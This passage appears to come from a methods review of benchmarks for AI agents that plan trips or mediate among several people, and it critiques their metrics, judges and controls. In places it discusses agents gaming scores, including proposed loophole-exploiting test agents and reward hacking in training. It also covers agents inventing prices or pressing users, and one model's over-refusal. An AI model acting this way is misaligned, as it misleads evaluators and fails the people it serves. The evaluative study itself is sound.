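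Cheng and colleagues also asked three people to grade 100 transcripts, 25 from each of four agents, using the judge's rubric. The judge's mean error was 0.77 grades, compared with 0.62 between annotators. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the judge adds only a little disagreement to an already subjective task.

But the two errors are computed differently. The judge's error is its average distance from each individual annotator's grade, while the annotators' error is their average distance from the median of their three grades, which is always one of those grades.

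Suppose three annotators give grades of 2, 3 and 5, and the judge gives 4. The judge differs from them by 2, 1 and 1 grades, an average of 1.33. The annotators differ from their median of 3 by 1, 0 and 2 grades, an average of 1.00, and from one another by 1, 2 and 3 grades, an average of 2.00. With three annotators, the average distance between pairs is always twice the average distance from the median. The human figure comparable to the judge's is therefore the distance between pairs, 1.24, rather than the distance from the median, 0.62.

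This makes the judge look better, since it is closer to a typical annotator than the annotators are to each other. No grader could have scored below 0.62, because the median is the grade with the smallest total distance from all three annotators' grades.

However, a difference of 1.24 suggests that the rubric leaves a lot to opinion, since two people choosing grades at random would differ by 1.6 on average. A small average error also doesn't prove that the judge can tell good conversations from bad ones. If most transcripts deserved a 4, a judge that gave 4 to everything would still have a small average error. Correlating the judge's grades with people's, separately for each aspect, would be more informative.

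Designers also need to know whether the judge's errors favour particular agents. Random errors mostly cancel out over the 1,950 runs per agent. But if one agent's style led the judge to grade that agent 0.77 too high on every aspect, its score would rise by about 19 points out of 100.

### ProMediate's consensus tracking

ProMediate follows agreement through the conversation instead of grading it as a whole. Liu and colleagues start from each party's written preferences and use GPT-4.1 for two steps after every message:

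1. **Extract the speaker's stance** on each topic the message mentions. Stances on other topics stay as they were.
2. **Score agreement between each pair of parties** on each topic, from 0 to 1. The score averages five aspects: shared goals, a common understanding of the problem, acceptance of the terms, cooperative tone and a similar way of making decisions.

The group's agreement on a topic is the average of the agreement scores for all pairs. Suppose three friends are discussing whether to visit a museum. A and C both want to go, so their agreement is 0.9. B objects, and scores 0.2 with A and 0.4 with C. The group's agreement is 0.50. If B later agrees to go and those two scores rise to 0.8 and 0.7, the group's agreement rises to 0.80.

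Several measures follow from these scores:

- **Consensus change** is average agreement over the last ten turns minus average agreement over the first ten. Using ten turns at each end reduces the effect of momentary swings.
- **Topic-level efficiency** is the change in agreement on a topic divided by the number of turns that mention it.
- **Response latency** is the delay between a fall in agreement of more than 0.1 within ten turns and the mediator's next message.
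- **Mediator effectiveness** compares the trend in agreement over the five turns before an intervention with the trend over the five turns after it. If agreement on the topic was falling by 0.02 per turn and then rises by 0.03 per turn, the result is 0.05.

Response latency is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues define it in turns but report it in seconds. They suggest that one model responds more slowly because it reasons more carefully, so the seconds seem to measure computing time. If so, a fast model could look attentive even if it let the parties argue for several turns before responding. The definition also gives an infinite delay to a mediator that never responds, so designers can't average the delays without setting a maximum.

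Mediator effectiveness scores can include recoveries that would have happened anyway. Mediators tend to step in after agreement falls, and a temporary fall often reverses without help. To estimate the mediator's contribution, a designer could restart the conversation from the same point several times, with and without the intervention.

Liu and colleagues had three people check 200 extracted stances. By majority vote, 83.5% were correct, 11% were wrong and the rest were uncertain. Each agreement score depends on two stances, so if errors were independent, both would be correct about 70% of the time. A wrong stance also stays in the record until that party mentions the topic again.

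Even so, when people compared two excerpts and chose the one with more consensus, they agreed with the metric in 91% of cases. This is good evidence that the metric usually gets the direction of a difference right, but weaker evidence about small differences, such as that between consensus changes of 10.7 and 7.0 percentage points for two mediators.

ProMediate also has GPT-4.1 grade each intervention from 1 to 5 on how well it deals with differing perceptions, emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication. People's grades were about 0.5 higher on average, but fell in the same band (low, medium or high) as the model's 90% of the time. These grades had almost no correlation with mediator effectiveness (0.01).

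Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Stubborn parties may reject good suggestions, and a good mediator may bring a hidden disagreement into the open, which lowers agreement before it helps. They call the second effect "constructive friction". If it is common, agreement should recover later in the conversation, so measuring over 20 turns instead of five should reveal a stronger correlation. A simpler possibility is that trends over five turns are too noisy to correlate strongly with other measures.

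### SoCRATES's topic-by-topic scoring

ProMediate carries forward the stances on topics that nobody mentions, but it rescores agreement on every topic at every turn. Yun and colleagues argue that this rescoring adds noise because irrelevant text can distract the judge.

Suppose a dispute has four topics and the latest message concerns only jobs. If the judge's scores for the other three topics each happen to drop by 0.14, average agreement falls by 0.105, although nobody has changed position. This drop would be large enough to count as a breakdown that the mediator should respond to.

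SoCRATES scores a topic only when it comes up. After the conversation ends, a judge reads it once for each topic and finds the turns where the parties discuss that topic or change their position on it. The judge grades agreement from 1 to 5 at those turns. The latest grade stands until the topic comes up again. The software converts the grades to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them across topics.

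To test this method, two annotators graded 1,844 short exchanges from 144 conversations. They agreed closely, and the table shows how well three other sets of grades correlated with theirs.

| Source of the grades | All exchanges | Final exchange only |
|---|---|---|
| SoCRATES's judge | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| ProMediate's method | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.33 | 0.53 |

The advantage remained when Yun and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 with Qwen3-235B as the judge. The correlations over all exchanges were then 0.79 for SoCRATES and 0.42 for ProMediate's method.

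The annotators, whom Yun and colleagues call experts, were two graduate students supervised by a researcher with training in negotiation. More importantly, they were instructed to carry forward a topic's previous grade when nobody mentioned it. SoCRATES's judge follows the same rule and ProMediate's doesn't, so the test favoured SoCRATES. The rule is sensible, but a fairer comparison would use only exchanges in which the topic came up.

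SoCRATES uses these scores to calculate its main measure, the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes compared with a run without a mediator. It also has two measures for each intervention. One of them, *intervention effectiveness*, is the share of the gap to full agreement that closes within five turns. Like ProMediate, SoCRATES does not compare this result with what would have happened without the intervention.

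*Intervention timeliness* is 100 if the mediator responds immediately to a drop in agreement, and 10 points lower for each turn of delay. A mediator can score well just by speaking often. One that spoke every third turn, whatever the parties said, would respond zero, one or two turns late and score 90 on average.

In Yun and colleagues' results, Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B spoke after nearly a third of the parties' turns. They had the highest timeliness scores of the eight mediators but removed the least disagreement. Timeliness scores also depended heavily on which model judged the conversations. Two judges' results correlated at 0.41 for timeliness, compared with 0.79 for the main measure. A designer who wants to measure timing should also penalise unnecessary interventions.

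### Due diligence in SocialReasoning-Bench

SocialReasoning-Bench compares an agent's actions with those of a competent representative. The representative follows a fixed procedure that Microsoft wrote for scheduling a meeting or buying a product for one user. It gathers relevant information before acting, opens with an offer that favours the user and concedes only after trying the better options. The *due diligence* score is the share of decisions on which the agent does what the representative would have done in the same situation.

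Suppose an agent checks the calendar, proposes the user's favourite time, then the second-best. When the other side refuses, it accepts a poor time even though a better one was still available. Three of its four decisions match the procedure, so it scores 0.75.

The benchmark's outcome score measures how much of the available benefit the agent obtained for its user. Microsoft divides both scores at 0.5 and combines them:

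| | Due diligence below 0.5 | Due diligence of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Good outcome** | Lucky | Robust |
| **Poor outcome** | Negligent | Ineffective |

All four agents tested got poor prices when buying products. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of these tasks, meaning it hardly tried, while the other three were ineffective in about 90%, meaning they tried and failed. The outcome score alone would not have shown this difference.

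Microsoft attributes failures by agents that score high on due diligence to a lack of ability. But the procedure they are scored against might get poor prices, or agents might follow most of it and go wrong on the decision that matters most, such as how much to concede. Running the procedure with the same sellers would help to settle this. If it also got poor prices, a high due diligence score would mean little.

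An agent also gets a lower *due diligence* score for using a good strategy that the designers didn't think of. This would be a bigger problem in group travel, where there may be several reasonable next steps. After hearing about the temple, an agent could ask the boyfriend to reconsider, ask his girlfriend how much she cares or look for a similar sight. A designer could accept any of these and mark down only clear mistakes, such as finalising the plan without asking about anyone's budget.

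Scores can also depend on who plays the other side. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) criticises SocialReasoning-Bench for using a language model as the counterparty, since outcomes then depend on that model, and instead scripts the counterparty's economic decisions. Microsoft has one model play the counterparty for every agent, which keeps the comparison fair but doesn't show whether the results would hold against a tougher opponent.

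Anyone running the benchmark should also choose the judge deliberately. According to Microsoft's *Running benchmarks*, the software can take a majority vote from several LLM judgements. But it uses the agents' default model as the judge unless the user names another, so a model could grade its own dialogue.

### Should process earn credit of its own?

One view is that a good conversation matters only because it leads to a good result. If a question improves the plan, the outcome score already includes the benefit, so extra points for asking would count it twice. They would also encourage agents to ask questions just to earn points. Kang and colleagues give no direct reward for questions because the agent may already know the decisive fact, or the other person may volunteer it.

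Even on this view, designers need to know which parts of the conversation helped, and Kang and colleagues developed a way to find out. Each of their tasks has two versions that differ in one hidden fact, such as whether Maya can attend the pitch, and no plan is right in both. After each turn, they ask the agent, outside the conversation, what plan it would record at that point. Once the hidden fact is known, a turn gets credit if the agent's plan now fits the version it is working on and the plan from the other version doesn't.

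Training a small model, Qwen3-8B, with this credit raised its success rate from 20.4% to 28.3%. The same training method reached 25.0% when it gave the whole reward at the end. The difference is 8 of 240 test tasks, which is only modest evidence for using the credit. But the idea would suit group travel. A copy of the agent could draft a plan after every round, and a question that revealed a strong refusal would get credit because the next draft would score better.

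The opposing view is that some conduct matters whatever the result. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* draws on the American law of agency, which requires a representative to be loyal, candid and diligent, to stay within their authority, and to keep confidences. A client whose representative reveals a secret has grounds for complaint even if the deal turns out well. The same can be true of travellers, as three cases show.

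**Ignoring a quiet user.** An agent may never ask the girlfriend anything and still produce a plan that happens to suit her. Over many tasks, such neglect should usually lower the outcome scores of quiet people. In GroupTravelBench, though, partners share many preferences, so an agent can often serve both by questioning one. Many people would still want to be asked. A program can count the travellers who received at least one question, and a judge can assess whether the agent took their answers seriously. A benchmark should not require equal numbers of questions, because some people have little to say.

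The outcome score can reward an agent for pressing someone to yield, because a concession may remove a penalty from the plan. Cheng and colleagues tell agents not to ask the same user about the same conflict more than twice, but none of their outcome measures directly penalises a third request. A program could count requests after a refusal, but it would need a judge's help to distinguish repeated pressure from a new offer, such as leaving the temple after an hour.

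**Inventing a price.** Suppose the agent tells the boyfriend that a hotel costs 300 yuan a night without looking it up, and he agrees to stay there. If the agent later finds the real price and puts it in the plan, the plan can pass every cost check even though he agreed based on a made-up number. A program can search earlier tool replies for each price the agent mentions, and a judge can check rounded figures and totals.

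These cases justify scoring the process separately, but not rewarding every sign of effort. Serious breaches, such as inventing facts to win agreement or revealing a secret, should be pass-or-fail conditions, so that an agent can't make up for them with a better plan. Kang and colleagues do this in their main measure, where a conversation that relies on invented authority fails even if the plan works. Pressure and neglect vary in degree, so they suit graded scores. Rounds, tool calls and response times can help explain an agent's results, but they shouldn't earn credit by themselves.

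Evidence also suggests that restraint needs its own score. *CoworkerBench* (2026) separates what an agent must do from what it must not do. Across nine models, more reasoning reduced failures to take required actions by 30%, but forbidden actions by only 10%. An average of the two would have hidden how little restraint improved.

Averaging process and outcome scores causes a similar problem in GroupTravelBench, which combines the judge's score with *Preference Completeness*, *Group Fairness* and *Plan Validity*. GPT-5.1 beats Qwen3.6-Max on this average, 41.3 to 36.8, only because the judge scores it higher. It does no better on any of the other three measures.

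## Testing what the scores respond to

An agent that plans a bad trip for six people may be poor at handling groups, or it may have lost track of a long conversation, written its tool calls in the wrong format, or been unable to plan a week in three cities even for one person. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened. To find out, a designer can rerun the same tasks with one feature changed and see whether the score changes.

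### Four useful controls

| Control | What changes | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| One spokesperson | One person answers for everybody, from the same preferences | How much the agent loses by dealing with several people |
| All preferences at the start | The agent gets everyone's full table and needn't ask | How much it loses by not finding out what people want |
| No conflict | The designer replaces disputed wishes with undisputed ones | How much it loses through disagreements |
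| No agent | The users talk among themselves, or get a standard plan | How much of the result they would have had anyway |

The scoring has to stay the same across all versions of the task. For example, a plan made through a spokesperson should still earn points from each original traveller's table. If an agent earns 8 points per traveller on the normal tasks, 9 with a spokesperson and 13 when given all the preferences at the start, its main weakness is finding out what people want. If it earns about 8 in all three versions, its main weakness is probably planning.

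The no-conflict control needs more care, because removing a disagreement also makes better plans possible. If the boyfriend on the Hainan trip no longer refuses Nanshan Temple, the whole group can go and his girlfriend's wish earns its full 2 points. Even a perfect agent would score higher on this version, so the designer should compare each score with that of the best known plan for the same version. Deleting his refusal would also leave the agent with one fewer preference to discover. Replacing it with a refusal of somewhere nobody wants to go keeps the number of preferences the same.

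In SoCRATES, Yun and colleagues run all 15 versions of their scenarios with and without a mediator. They keep only disputes that ended in deadlock in three trial runs, so a designer who copies this should use a new run without a mediator as the baseline. A dispute that the parties would settle without help 30% of the time still has about a one in three chance of ending in deadlock three times in a row and entering the benchmark. If one of those deadlocked runs served as the baseline, a mediator that did nothing would seem to help whenever the parties happened to settle.

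### What the Muses-Bench controls found

Yang and colleagues applied the spokesperson control to meeting scheduling. They kept the participants, the constraints and the timing of disclosures the same, but had a single organiser speak for everyone, answering only from the participants' calendars. The meeting still had to suit the original participants. The table shows the percentage of meetings scheduled successfully.

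| Agent | Full disclosure, several people | Full disclosure, one organiser | Partial disclosure, several people | Partial disclosure, one organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4 | 89.7 | 59.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 94.4 | 56.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 76.9 | 50.9 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68.9 | 90.3 | 70.7 | 85.9 |

Success rose by 15 to 32 points, so finding a suitable time was not the main difficulty. With an organiser, partial disclosure still lowered success for three of the four agents by 4 to 17 points, which suggests that asking for missing information is a separate and usually smaller problem. Yang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of each person.

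The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because using an organiser changes several things at once. Simulated participants negotiate, write more text and sometimes misstate their availability, while the organiser only reports what the calendars contain. Success also depends on which model plays the participants, so some of the gain may come from removing their mistakes. In a stricter control, one organiser would forward every participant's messages word for word, with names attached. If success stayed low, the number of people talking to the agent would not be the cause.

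Yang and colleagues also found that nearly all models follow instructions less accurately when users disagree. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy, for example, fell from 86% to 62%. But the scenarios with and without conflict contain different requests, which might differ in difficulty. The researchers therefore gave the agent individual requests from both kinds of scenario, one at a time. The gaps below are accuracy in the harmonious scenarios minus accuracy in the conflict scenarios, in percentage points.

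| Agent | Gap with all users present | Gap with one request at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.6 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.8 | −4.3 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, most or all of the gap in scores between the conflict scenarios and the others remains when only one user makes a request. The requests in the conflict scenarios are apparently harder for these models even without a conflict. For GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B, most of the gap disappears, so conflict itself probably lowers their scores. The comparison is rough because the single requests came from top-ranking users in the conflict scenarios and from arbitrarily chosen users in the others.

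Formatting errors are a less likely explanation. A malformed answer scores zero, but at least 98% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro in the conflict scenarios were in the required format.

Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly lost accuracy (6.7 points) in the control with inverted job titles, described earlier. Most of the agents tested were therefore following the stated authority levels, not guessing from titles.

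Yang and colleagues reran the scenarios about confidential information with only one person talking to the agent, and the effects were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score rose from 78.3 to 89.6, as one would expect if the other people had been a distraction. But GPT-5.2's score fell from 100.0 to 68.1, Qwen3-30B's fell by 8.5 points, and GPT-4o-mini's fell by 4.2 points.

All four agents were also more helpful to authorised people who talked to them alone. GPT-5.2's helpfulness score rose from 60.3 to 99.5, so its perfect privacy when others were present came partly from refusing too much. Extra people can make a task harder by different amounts for different agents, so a designer has to run the control separately for each one.

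### Other explanations for low scores in GroupTravelBench

The published GroupTravelBench results include no controls of this kind, so several other explanations remain open.

Cheng and colleagues left six models out of the main results because they couldn't complete the tasks reliably. MiniMax-M2.5 often wrote malformed tool calls, Kimi-K2.5 used wrong tool names, two Qwen3 models kept repeating the same searches, and Llama 3 and Llama 3.3 mostly failed to produce usable calls. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that long planning conversations with several people are hard. But a model that can't call a tool would also fail with one traveller, so measuring how much difficulty the group adds would require a single-traveller version of the tasks.

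The same problem affects models that remained in the evaluation. Qwen3.5-Plus produced a plan in only 73.2% of runs, and its average Group Utility was 8.63. If runs without a plan count as zero, its finished plans averaged about 11.8 points per traveller, more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 10.5. The finished runs may have been the easier ones, but a designer should publish averages for both all runs and finished runs so readers can separate weak plans from missing ones.

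**Local transport.** The most common error in the four models' plans was a missing local journey, which occurred about 25,000 to 74,000 times per model. The second most common was a journey that started from the wrong place, which occurred 6,000 to 33,000 times. People travelling alone need local transport too, so these errors reveal little about how well a model plans for a group, although splitting up does create more journeys to record. A program could insert the missing journeys, with realistic travel times, and check the plans again. Any remaining failures would reveal more about planning for a group.

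The agent's instructions include the scoring rules, so the benchmark tests how well the agent optimizes a known formula. It might weigh people's wishes differently if someone simply asked it to plan a good trip. Running some tasks without the rules would show how much they affect the agent's behavior.

The instructions may also help explain why compromises are rare. They allow but don't require the agent to ask for one when the scoring rules don't settle a conflict. Cheng and colleagues blame weak conflict resolution and incomplete knowledge of preferences, but some agents may simply have added up the scores and not asked for a compromise.

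**Group size.** Preference Completeness and Group Fairness fall as groups grow, and Cheng and colleagues conclude from this that coordination is the main bottleneck. But larger groups also visit more cities, so some of the fall in Preference Completeness may come from having more cities to ask about. Removing travellers one by one from the same trip would keep the cities and dates fixed.

### How certain the averages are

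Average Group Utility hardly changed when Cheng and colleagues repeated the same 650 tasks. For GPT-5.1, the standard deviation across three runs was 0.02 points. But repeating the same tasks doesn't measure how much the average depends on which tasks the designers generated. If an agent's scores varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of its average would be 5/√650, or about 0.2 points, which is ten times the variation between GPT-5.1's runs.

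A *paired bootstrap* estimates this uncertainty for the difference between two agents:

1. For each task, average each agent's runs and subtract one agent's average from the other's.
2. Draw 650 tasks at random from the original 650, allowing repeats, and average their differences.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

Pairing matters because some tasks offer many more points than others. Suppose agent A scores 12, 9, 4, 15 and 8 on five tasks, and agent B scores 11, 7, 3, 14 and 6. Agent A is ahead by 1 or 2 points on every task, so every resampled average difference lies between 1 and 2. If the designer treated the scores as two unrelated sets, the interval would run from roughly −4 to 7. Five tasks are too few for a real comparison, but ignoring the pairing also widens the interval with hundreds of tasks.

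The interval calculation also has to group the three runs of each task. Treating all 1,950 runs as separate tasks would make the interval too narrow, because an agent that does well on a task once will probably do well on it again.

Yang and colleagues report paired intervals for their controls. None of the eight intervals for the single organiser includes zero, so the benefit is clear, but its size is uncertain because each comparison rests on only about 100 meetings. For example, Qwen3-30B's gain of 15.2 points under partial disclosure has an interval from 6.1 to 24.2. The evidence on job titles is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 12.5, but one such result among four models could be due to chance.

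Resampling tasks can't reveal errors that all the tasks share. If one language model plays every user or wrote every preference, its tendencies affect every resample equally.

### Simple agents that should fail

A designer can also test the scores with deliberately bad agents. If a bad agent does well on a measure, the measure has a flaw that the designer might otherwise miss until a real agent exploits it. The three bad agents below are proposals, not published tests.

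| Test agent | What it does | Measure it should expose | What a sound benchmark would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The silent planner | Plans from the opening messages and asks nothing | Group Utility and Group Fairness | Both well below those of agents that ask good questions |
| The hoarder | Records every possible preference for everybody | Preference Completeness | High recall but very low precision |
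| The presser | Asks everyone to give up every refusal and limit | Group Utility on effective preferences | Little gain on original preferences, and a large concession loss |

**The silent planner** shows how many points an agent can get from popular sights and common sense. Each opening message reveals one to three of a traveller's roughly 23 preferences, so the planner's Preference Completeness should be between 4 and 13, plus any lucky guesses.

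One real agent, Qwen3-30B in its reasoning mode, comes close to this because it hardly talked to the travellers before planning. Its Group Utility was 6.2 points per traveller, compared with 7.2 for GPT-5.1, which had the longest conversations. Their Group Fairness scores were almost the same, at 48.6 for Qwen3-30B and 48.1 for GPT-5.1. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that Group Fairness hardly responds to whether the agent consulted anybody.

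**The hoarder** records in its table that everybody both loves and refuses everything. It tests the earlier objection to Preference Completeness, and could score higher than every honest agent on that measure. Its plans should be no better than the silent planner's, because such a table is useless for planning.

**The presser** scores higher with every penalty it gets people to waive. Two compromises on strong preferences could save one traveller 4 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads Qwen3.6-Max by only 0.8 points per traveller. The LLM judge should also give the presser a low grade for handling conflicts. If it doesn't, the grade probably reflects agreement rather than good mediation.

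Muses-Bench already guards against a similar agent, one that refuses every request. Such an agent would get a perfect privacy score, so Yang and colleagues always report that score alongside how well the agent served authorised people.

### Using the scores as training rewards

These weaknesses matter more when developers train agents on the scores. During training, an agent tries many behaviours and learns to repeat those that score well, so a loophole that no agent uses today can become its main strategy.

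Developers are starting to use benchmarks to train AI mediators as well as to test them. In *Evaluating Proactive AI Mediators in Multi-Party Conversation with ProMediate*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues propose using their benchmark's metrics as "high-signal reward labels" for training mediators. *ProMediConv* (2026), a benchmark for mediating legal disputes, includes a mediator trained first on the benchmark's own training conversations and then with a reward based on AI feedback.

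GUIDE, the method in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, trains a facilitator for groups of three by changing its playbook, a written list of rules for when to speak and what to say. The underlying language model stays the same. The training material came from 432 conversations in which real people discussed a policy, negotiated over money or chose a charity, with a facilitator following instructions written by the researchers.

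In each of 30 rounds, one model draws lessons from transcripts and participants' feedback, and another edits the playbook. An LLM judge then compares what the facilitator would do under the old and new rules at the same points in real conversations. The judge isn't told which rules are new. Its verdicts guide the next edits, and rules that repeatedly do harm are removed.

The researchers' first judge agreed poorly with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Training with this judge produced a rule that the facilitator must speak after a fixed number of messages, which no human annotator had endorsed. When the researchers had the judge first classify the state of the conversation, for example as productive, stalled or settled, kappa rose to 0.70. This figure comes from the same 50 decision points that guided the revision, so agreement on new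 conversations may be lower.

The final playbook had 53 rules. On conversations kept out of training, the judge preferred the playbook's decisions to the original facilitator's 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers then tested the playbook live with 154 new groups.

| Live result | Original instructions | Learned playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Friction and anger, from 1 to 5 | 1.60 | 1.42 |
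| Comfort speaking up, from 1 to 5 | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% |
| Negotiated deals with a valid split of the money | 84.6% | 76.8% |
| Facilitator messages per conversation | 5.3 | 4.0 |

Participants reported less friction, and the facilitator talked less. The drops in agreement and valid deals could be due to chance. But deals that did not share out the whole pot rose from 3 of 130 to 12 of 138, and a facilitator could have caught these errors by speaking up. People also rated the learned facilitator as less productive, even after the researchers adjusted for this group's lower expectations of AI. The two sets of groups came from separate studies, so some of the differences may not be due to the playbook.

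The results were therefore clearly positive with the judge but mixed with people. One likely reason is that the judge scored each decision separately. Staying silent is often the better choice at a given moment, but a facilitator that stays silent nearly every time can seem absent. Among participants who had been keen on AI facilitation, those who ended up dissatisfied had received an average of 3.5 facilitator messages per conversation, compared with 4.1 for those who stayed satisfied.

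The judge also complicates comparisons between training methods. Training on participants' feedback as well as the judge's verdicts improved the win rate by only 0.6 points over training on the verdicts alone, which could easily be chance. But the same judge graded both versions, which favours the one trained only on its verdicts.

Anyone who trains on a group benchmark should therefore use different models as judge and simulated users in the final test than in training, and keep some measures, such as precision and concession loss, out of the reward. If those measures get worse while the reward improves, the agent has probably found a loophole. The judge should also be checked again after training. Liu and colleagues compared their consensus metric with people's judgements using conversations from mediators that had not been trained to raise it. A trained mediator may produce many more of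 the kinds of conversation that the metric gets wrong.

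## Reading and reporting the results

A benchmark score depends on the agent and its settings, the tasks, and the simulated users. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues published the GroupTravelBench results below. Each figure is an average over three runs of all 650 tasks. Group Utility is in points per traveller, and the other columns are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Agent | Group Utility | Preference Completeness | Group Fairness | Plan Validity | Judge score | Runs with a plan |
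|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.47 | 64.0 | 54.2 | 8.0 | 92.3 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 9.66 | 31.0 | 52.1 | 7.0 | 57.3 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 8.63 | 30.0 | 44.9 | 12.0 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 7.35 | 26.0 | 49.0 | 3.0 | 45.4 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.21 | 31.0 | 48.1 | 1.0 | 85.2 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 6.97 | 21.0 | 41.9 | 1.0 | 43.7 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 6.20 | 18.0 | 48.6 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 100.0 |
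| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 6.12 | 18.0 | 41.7 | 1.0 | 22.9 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 5.72 | 22.0 | 47.6 | 0.0 | 24.8 | 100.0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the strongest agent here and leads on every score except Plan Validity. No agent reached 55 on fairness or exceeded 12 on validity.

Qwen3.5-Plus had the best validity score, but it also failed most often to produce any plan. If the score counts missing plans as invalid, about 16% of the plans it finished were valid, twice DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share. However, it may have finished mainly the easier tasks, which would inflate this share as well as its Group Utility.

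The overall averages also don't show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead in Group Utility nearly disappeared on hard tasks. It beat Qwen3.6-Max by 0.92 points on easy tasks and 1.32 on medium ones, but by only 0.03 on hard ones (10.36 to 10.33). Having far more information about what people wanted apparently gave it almost no advantage on the hard tasks, which had the longest trips and the largest groups.

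### Good conversations and mediocre plans

GPT-5.1 came second on the judge's score but fifth of nine on Group Utility. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as strong interaction but weak optimisation of the final plan. That is plausible, but GPT-5.1 ran without extended reasoning, while every other model except one version of Qwen3-4B used it. Extended reasoning probably helps more with planning a week for six people than with asking a polite question, so the gap between GPT-5.1's two rankings may be due more to this setting than to the model.

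The judge's separate grades help a little in interpreting the results. GPT-5.1 scored 77.3 for avoiding invented facts and 76.9 for considerate plans, against 86.8 and 90.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. To reach its overall score of 85.2, GPT-5.1 must have averaged about 91 on tool use, interaction and conflict handling.

Despite its well-regarded conversations, GPT-5.1 recorded only 31% of preferences over an average of 8.9 rounds, the same share that Qwen3.6-Max recorded in 2.2 rounds. GPT-5.1 may have asked about things the travellers had no view on, or failed to write down their answers. Qwen3.6-Max may have guessed. Qwen3-30B seems likely to have guessed some preferences, since it recorded 18% after half a round of conversation and the opening messages reveal at most about 13%.

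The two scores rank the nine agents similarly, with a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order, so the results don't show that good conversation is useless. GPT-5.1 is the main exception. The disagreement between the scores doesn't show that the judge is wrong, because the judge isn't asked how many wishes the plan fulfils. No travellers rated GPT-5.1's or Qwen3.6-Max's plans, so the scores can't settle which plans people would rather travel with.

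### What happens as groups grow

As groups grow from two people to six, Preference Completeness and Group Fairness fall while Group Utility rises, partly because larger groups take longer trips. In groups of six, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still recorded 57% of preferences, while the other agents recorded about 25%.

Group size and trip length are closely correlated across the tasks. Of the 74 tasks for pairs, 65 are easy. Of the 205 tasks for groups of six, none are easy and 125 are hard. Dividing Group Utility by the average number of cities reverses the trend.

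| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of cities | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points per traveller | 9.46 | 11.35 | 10.36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points per traveller per city | 6.6 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.1, points per traveller | 6.35 | 7.44 | 7.78 |
| GPT-5.1, points per traveller per city | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

This correction is rough, because a preference for flying counts once no matter how many cities the group visits. But the points clearly don't increase as fast as the number of cities.

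Cheng and colleagues suggest that agents collect points by satisfying "the vocal majority" and neglect the rest. The published scores can't confirm this, because they don't show who received the points. Researchers could test it by comparing each traveller's points with how much that traveller said.

*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 26 November 2026), a benchmark for voice assistants that several people talk to at once, isolated the effect of group size better. It ran each of 100 scenarios with two or three participants and again with four to seven. The capable agents consistently had lower success rates with the larger groups. Success requires the agent to handle every participant's request correctly and keep every secret, so some of the drop would occur even if the agent served each person equally well. An agent that gets each person's request right 90% of the time, independently, would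 satisfy everybody in 73% of groups of three and 53% of groups of six. Also reporting the success rate per person would show whether the agent serves each individual worse in larger groups.

Yang and colleagues found the same direction in Muses-Bench, where larger meetings took more turns to arrange and failed more often.

### Why compromises were rare

On average, 67% of GroupTravelBench tasks had no compromise, but about 23% of tasks contain no counted conflict and so give little reason to ask for a compromise. Even if none of those tasks had one, at least 57% of the tasks with a conflict had none either.

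Cheng and colleagues attribute the low number of compromises to weak conflict resolution and incomplete knowledge of people's preferences. We can roughly estimate how much incomplete knowledge could explain. An agent must know both preferences in a conflict to notice it. If GPT-5.1 recorded each preference independently with a probability of 31%, it would know both about 10% of the time. With an average of 7.5 conflicts per task, it would notice fewer than one, and it obtained 0.26 compromises. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 64%, would notice about three and obtained 0.65. Incomplete knowledge could therefore explain most of GPT-5.1's low count but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The independence assumption is probably wrong in detail, since an agent that asks everyone about food will learn both preferences in many food conflicts.

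Only successful requests count, so an agent that asked five unwilling travellers would look the same as one that never asked. Designers should therefore publish the number of requests and refusals next to the number of agreements. More compromises aren't necessarily better. Qwen3-30B obtained 0.31 compromises per task in half a round of conversation, more than GPT-5.1 did in nearly nine rounds, but its plans were worth less.

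### Muses-Bench in November 2026

Yang and colleagues released Muses-Bench in April 2026 and added newer models on 11 November, bringing the total to 26. The table shows eight of them. Usefulness is the share of authorised people who got the information they were entitled to.

| Agent | Meetings scheduled (%) | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 80.1 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 73.1 | 97.6 | 74.8 |
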